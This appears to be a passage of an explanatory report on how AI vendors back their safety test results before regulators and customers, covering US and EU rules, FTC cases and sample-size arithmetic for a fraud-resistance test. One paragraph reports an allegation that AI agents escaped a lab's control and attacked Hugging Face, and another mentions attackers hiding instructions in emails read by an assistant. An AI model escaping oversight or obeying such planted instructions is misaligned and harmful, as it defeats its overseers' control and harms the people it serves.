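New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's. Developers must publish a report when they release a model, and large developers must disclose more. So, as in California, a filing could probably be supported by either private held-out results or public benchmark scores.

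New York has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers will also submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Penalties for false statements or missing reports can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

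New York may also be able to do more of its own checking. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state center at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help officials review companies' safety frameworks. If the center can test only the public version of a model, it can rerun public benchmarks and run its own private tests, but it can't confirm a developer's results on private items or on a version without safeguards. Illinois's law, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, goes further in one respect by adding independent audits of safety compliance.

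### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and assign a board committee to oversee the work. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes.

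The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

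A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore report successful audits after very different amounts of work.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. A private test could support that assessment if the auditor can examine its items and rerun it. A public benchmark score would be less useful because it usually measures how a model responds to prompts, not whether the company's monitoring would catch misbehavior. Either could satisfy the accord, because it sets no standard of evidence.

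Outside evaluators doubt that the tests are ready for this role. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much about a model outside the test settings. An independent auditor can catch scoring errors but can't broaden what a test covers.

### What officials can see

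Confidential submission is most useful when publishing the evidence would destroy its value or help criminals. The vendor can let a regulator check its 2,000 private items in confidence, which keeps them mostly secret.

The amount of evidence that officials can get varies widely between the regimes:

| Regime | Public evidence | Confidential evidence | Testing by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | A summary, if necessary for managing risk | The unredacted Model Report, with samples of inputs and outputs and more on request | The Commission can demand access to models |
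| California | Summaries of risk assessments and results, with redactions | Summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 gives no specific power to test |
| New York, from January 2027 | Release reports and safety frameworks | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | A state center will run evaluations |
| White House Accord | No required test results | A company's auditor examines its controls | No government testing required |

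The federal government has a separate voluntary process for examining frontier models before release, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Officials who can see the test items or transcripts, or have the evaluation re-run, can make the same checks as an outside auditor. An unredacted report can also show the threshold the developer used and any bad results it left out of the public summary.

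Officials could learn even more by writing their own items, because the developer couldn't have tuned its model on them. They would have to allow for chance when comparing the results. If a regulator wrote 2,000 items as hard as the vendor's, it would need to find at least 17 failures for the difference from the vendor's six to be statistically significant.

### The objection to confidential filing

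Critics can reasonably object that outsiders can't check evidence filed confidentially. The public must trust officials who may lack time or expertise, or be too close to the industry. Rivals can't examine the test either, although they have the knowledge and motive to find its mistakes. Epoch AI overlooked many errors in its own FrontierMath problems until an AI-assisted review, so a regulator reading a sample could easily miss subtle flaws.

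A confidential copy given to a regulator could also leak. The EU's AI Act has confidentiality rules for information sent to the AI Office, and California must limit access to internal-use reports to staff who need them. Those rules reduce the risk of a leak, but each additional copy still adds to it.

Regulators could answer much of the objection by publishing their conclusions but not the test items. For example, an official could report rerunning a test on 2,000 private items and finding seven failures where the developer had reported six. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it doesn't oblige the AI Office to publish such findings. California's emergency office will publish anonymized reports on safety incidents each year from 2027, but SB 53 doesn't require similar reports on evaluations.

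The Code gives outsiders some other protections. External evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. Providers must give independent evaluators access to a model after its release, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A vendor can add further protection by publishing a hash of its test set when it files and releasing the items after it retires them.

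A confidential filing is a good basis for a regulator's own decision, provided that officials examine the evidence. It gives customers and rivals little information unless the regulator publishes its conclusions. The filing alone doesn't show that anyone has verified the developer's score.

### A filing order for the example vendor

The example vendor could still have to show its evidence to an official, for example if a bank's regulator asked about the assistant the bank uses. It could arrange the filing as follows:

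1. **The claim and its limits.** The vendor states what it is claiming, which version of the assistant the claim covers, and what result would make it withdraw the claim.
2. **The private result.** It reports the 6 unsafe responses in 2,000, with the corrected estimate and its range.
3. **The public result.** It reports no unsafe responses in 1,000, with the harness, settings and what it knows about contamination.
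4. **The other results.** These include refusals of harmless requests and the scores of the two versions it decided not to release.
5. **The confidential annex.** This contains the design documents, the 200 templates, the six failed transcripts, a random sample of the others, the grader's error rates and the full test logs.
6. **Access for a re-run.** The vendor keeps the tested version available and offers officials a way to test it with their own items.

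The private result comes first, as it does in the vendor's statement to clients. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't check it, but the annex largely solves this for a regulator. If the regulator accepts only a public summary, the private result should still come first, but the vendor should have an outside evaluator confirm it.

The vendor doesn't have to give the regulator every test item at once. It could provide a random sample and let the regulator inspect the rest on the vendor's own computers, as it could with an outside auditor. An outside evaluator that has run the test should send its report directly to the regulator so that the vendor can't edit it.

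The Code's rules for updating a Model Report would also suit the vendor. A provider that deliberately changes its model and materially undermines its safety case by doing so must update the report before putting the change on the market. For the vendor, such a change might be letting the assistant issue refunds that an employee used to approve. The vendor should also file an update if its supplier replaces the underlying model, the private items leak, someone finds a serious grading error, or the assistant causes or nearly causes serious harm. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. Providers that sign the Code must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, and the vendor could follow the same schedule.

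The vendor should also decide in advance which new test result would trigger an update. Suppose it runs 2,000 fresh items of the same kind and difficulty every six months. If it waited for a statistically significant rise, from 6 failures to at least 17, it would miss a doubling of the true failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6% about 90% of the time. A trigger of 12 failures would catch that doubling about 54% of the time and cause a false alarm about 2% of the time if the true rate stayed at 0.3%. These figures assume independent items, and related items would make false alarms more common. The vendor should choose the lower trigger, because an unnecessary update does little harm compared with leaving a regulator to rely on an outdated result.

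## Making safety claims to customers

A customer sees much less of the example vendor's evidence than a regulator could. The customer has the brochure, perhaps a linked document, and whatever answers the vendor will give. Advertising law partly makes up for this by requiring the vendor to have evidence, even if customers never see it.

### The reasonable basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim about its product before publishing it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim implies that the company has support for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. A vendor that publishes a failure rate without testing for it therefore breaks the law even if a later test confirms the rate, though the FTC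 may then decide not to sue.

How much evidence the vendor needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If the advertisement claims a level of support, as in "tests prove", the vendor must have at least that much. The example vendor couldn't write "independent tests show", because its own staff ran both tests. The vendor also needs evidence for any claim that customers could reasonably infer from the advertisement. They could reasonably take "99.7% safe" to cover ordinary conversations, which the vendor hasn't tested.

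Claims about health benefits or safety features need stronger support. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, qualified people must have produced the evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. It is unclear whether a chatbot's resistance to fraud counts as a safety feature, but the vendor would be wise to assume it does.

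The rule doesn't require a vendor to publish its test items. The FTC normally asks for the evidence privately, so a secret test can support a public claim. The vendor does need dated records, including the items, transcripts and grading decisions, to show that it had the evidence before it made the claim. The rule makes it riskier for a vendor to invent a number, but it doesn't help the customer tell a good test from a poor one.

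The nearest European Union equivalent for business customers is the directive on misleading and comparative advertising (2006/114/EC), which lets courts and authorities order an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive gives them the same power when the customers are consumers. Courts and authorities must consider the advertiser's legitimate interests, so a vendor could probably ask to show its private test items in confidence. The main difference is that in the United States, an advertiser commits a violation simply by lacking evidence when the claim appears.

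### Pieces Technologies and the missing definition

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a product that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the model made up. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office said the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals.

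Pieces agreed that when it advertises a metric for its generative AI products, it will clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the dispute. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

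The definition of "severe" was the most important caveat. If it covered only errors that harmed a patient, the rate would be far lower than if it covered every invented diagnosis. The number of summaries checked was almost as important. By the zero-failure formula, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. If its reviewers missed half of the severe hallucinations, it would need to check about 600,000.

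A hospital couldn't have checked the figure by reading summaries. If the true rate were ten times the advertised limit, a hospital that read 1,000 summaries would still have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Customers depend more on a vendor's account of its method when the advertised failure rate is lower.

### Workado and the wrong kind of text

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mostly to marketers and other people who write for a living. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleged that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

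The 98.3% figure came from the students' own test on academic writing. They had also tested the model on other writing, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. They had posted all these results online.

Workado needed to say what kind of text its accuracy claim covered, as in "98.3% accurate on academic writing, and at best 74.5% on other writing." The students had kept their training data out of the test, so contamination wasn't the problem. The evidence was public, but a customer would have had to know which model the tool used and then look up its results.

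The FTC also made the case sound a little simpler than it was by reducing two measures of accuracy to one number. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, though the complaint gives that figure only for AI-written text. The complaint compares the tool's performance on that text to a coin toss. But if half of the texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the tool must have correctly passed about 96% of the human-written ones, while a coin toss would have passed half.

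Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The company can't make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and that Workado must describe it on its product pages within a day of making a claim. The same practice is sensible for any vendor that publishes a test score.

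### Cases from 2026

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the FTC's current policy as a "dual approach". The agency now brings fewer cases about what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false statements about those products.

One such case shows that the rules protect business customers too. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000. They had sold an advertising service that supposedly used AI to analyze conversations picked up by people's phones and other devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists, according to the National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026). Most of the intended customers were small businesses, which had no way to see how the service worked.

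Several states have sued OpenAI over broader assurances of safety. Eight attorneys general sued on October 14, alleging that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Texas has sued under the same law it used against Pieces (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). OpenAI replied that it works with experts to reduce risks and supports industry-wide standards.

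California's suit is more directly about testing. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in November, the state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but they suggest that a vendor should have evidence for its claims about its testing process ("we monitor every test") as well as for its scores.

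### Why a vendor's number may not carry over

The text Workado's customers submitted differed from the text in the test. A company that buys the example vendor's assistant can have the same problem even if the vendor reports its test accurately, because the assistant will run in a different setting from the test.

The customer will write its own instructions for the assistant. If it tells the assistant to do almost anything to keep upset users happy, the assistant may approve refunds that it refused in the vendor's test. The customer may also turn off a filter that blocks too many legitimate requests. The vendor measured its 0.3% figure with all filters on, so that figure may not apply to the customer's setup.

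Giving an assistant tools can change how much harm a failure causes, as well as how often it fails. A mistake that would only produce a bad reply from an assistant without tools may send money if the assistant can issue refunds. If the customer lets it read incoming emails, attackers can hide instructions in them, and the vendor's test of fraud and privacy requests did not cover such attacks.

Suppose the vendor wrote all its items in English, but a fifth of the misuse attempts at the new customer are in Spanish. If the assistant fails on 3% of the Spanish attempts and 0.3% of the English ones, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.84%, nearly three times the advertised figure.

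The number of failures depends most on who the customer's users are. At 10,000 conversations a day, if 1 in 200 is an attempt at misuse and the assistant fails on 0.3% of attempts, it will fail about once a week. If 1 in 20 is an attempt, as might happen at a bank targeted by fraudsters, it will fail about ten times a week. Professional fraudsters are also likely to be better at misusing the assistant than the vendor's staff, which would raise the failure rate above 0.3%.

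### What practitioners do with benchmark scores

In *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included professors, engineers, a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models with each other, but few treated a score as proof that a model was good enough. A bad score was more likely to stop a project than a good score was to get a model approved. A software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark, and a research scientist who built safety tests got "very nervous" when colleagues wanted to do so. The venture capitalist said that public benchmarking had "become like propaganda".

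People working on products and policy mostly complained that benchmarks didn't resemble real use. One research scientist couldn't use public safety benchmarks because their company defined "safe" as complying with its own policy. Many interviewees had built private tests instead. An engineer kept the test data secret and made sure the model providers wouldn't retain it or train on it. But interviewees often found even their own tests inadequate for major decisions, and people in all three groups wanted humans to try the model as well.

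The sample is small, most of the interviewees were men, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. None had a job title in purchasing, and the interviews took place in September 2024, before agents were in wide use. The study therefore can't show how common these views are among today's buyers. Its main finding is still good advice for them. They can use a vendor's score to rule a product out, but should test it themselves before approving it.

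### Questions for the vendor

The vendor's full statement should already give the details of the test. A customer can use its meeting with the vendor to find out how far the result applies to its own business:

1. Which of your test items most resemble our users' requests, and how did the assistant do on those?
2. Did you test the product we would be buying, with the same filters and tools?
3. Which languages did you test, and what was the result in each?
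4. Can we read the failed conversations?
5. Who supplies the underlying model, and how much notice do you get before it changes?
6. What evidence did you have on file when you first published this number?

The fourth question is probably the most useful. The customer could read six failed conversations in a few minutes and see whether the failures were embarrassing or expensive. The vendor may have a good reason not to hand over working attacks, but it could show the conversations on a call or let an outside auditor read them. A vendor that can't answer the sixth question may not have had a reasonable basis for its claim.

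### The customer's own test

The customer's test should use the customer's own traffic, with personal details removed, and give the assistant the same instructions, filters and tools it will have after launch. If the assistant can issue refunds, the test needs dummy accounts.

A random sample of conversations is a poor test of misuse. If 1 in 200 conversations is an attempt at misuse, a sample of 300 will contain only one or two. The customer should instead collect requests that its staff or fraud team have flagged as suspicious. It should also run a separate sample of ordinary requests to see how often the assistant refuses them.

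To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the customer needs about 300 items with no failures (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). Two people can read 300 responses in a few days, so the customer doesn't need an automatic grader.

But a good assistant may well fail this test. If the assistant's true failure rate on these requests is 0.3%, it has only a 41% chance of passing all 299 items. The customer can make the test fairer by using more items and allowing a few failures. Passing the test in any row below rules out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence.

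| Failures allowed | Items needed | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |

The customer has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 299 items but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The figures also assume independent items, so they don't apply to 300 copies of the same refund trick.

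When an old conversation is replayed, only the assistant's next reply is realistic, because the recorded user's later messages were replies to a person or an older system. So a few staff should also spend some hours trying to trick the assistant in live conversations. If they find a serious failure, the customer should take it seriously even if the assistant passed the main test.

### Contract terms for model updates

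A test result applies only to the version tested, and the vendor or its supplier may replace the model a month later. The customer should ask for written notice, perhaps 30 days in advance, of any change to the model, filters or built-in instructions. The vendor will need an exception for urgent security fixes, and it can't promise more notice than its own supplier gives.

Notice of a new version is of little use unless the customer can act on it. The contract should let the customer test the new version while the old one is still running, and should specify what happens if the new version fails. For example, the contract could let the customer stay on the old version until the vendor fixes the problem, or leave without a penalty.

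Suppose the customer re-tests with 773 items and allows up to three failures. An update that raised the failure rate to 1% would have a 95% chance of failing the test. An update that left the rate at 0.3% would still fail about 20% of the time, which is tolerable if failing the test only means that the two sides read the conversations and run the old version on the same items. The re-test would often miss a smaller change, such as a rise from 0.3% to 0.5%.

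The contract should also forbid the vendor and its supplier from storing the customer's test items or training on them. Since the customer may not be able to verify compliance, it should add new items to each re-test. The customer should also attach the vendor's safety statement to the contract, so that if the statement is false, it can claim a breach without waiting for a regulator to act. Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get all of these terms. If so, they should at least insist on notice of updates.

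### Short wording for customers

The example vendor needs a version of its statement that fits in a brochure. It could write:

> In October 2026, version 3 of our assistant gave unsafe responses to 6 of 2,000 attempts to commit fraud or obtain another person's data. Our staff wrote and ran this test in English, with all filters on, and no outsider has checked it. The true rate on requests like these could be as high as 1.5%. The assistant also refused 40 of 1,000 harmless requests. Your results will depend on your instructions, tools and users, so please test it on your own conversations first. [Link: how we tested]

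A caveat belongs in the brochure if a customer who missed it would probably think the assistant safer or more useful than the evidence supports. Such caveats include the kind of request tested, the upper end of the range and the lack of an outside check. Pieces would have needed to put its definition of "severe" next to its number, and Workado would have needed to add the words "on academic writing". A link to the caveat doesn't correct a misleading headline, because many customers won't click on it.

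The linked document can include what a customer needs to check the result, such as the categories of the 200 templates, the grader's accuracy, the settings and the history of earlier versions. The vendor can also report its public benchmark result there, since that result was zero and leaving it out of the brochure doesn't make the assistant look safer. The document can also disclose that the vendor chose the best of three versions, because that choice had only a small effect on the result. If the vendor had chosen the best of 100, it should mention that in the brochure itself.

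The vendor should finish the linked document before it publishes the brochure, and keep a dated copy with the test records. When the vendor releases version 4, it should remove the old figure or state that the figure applies only to version 3.
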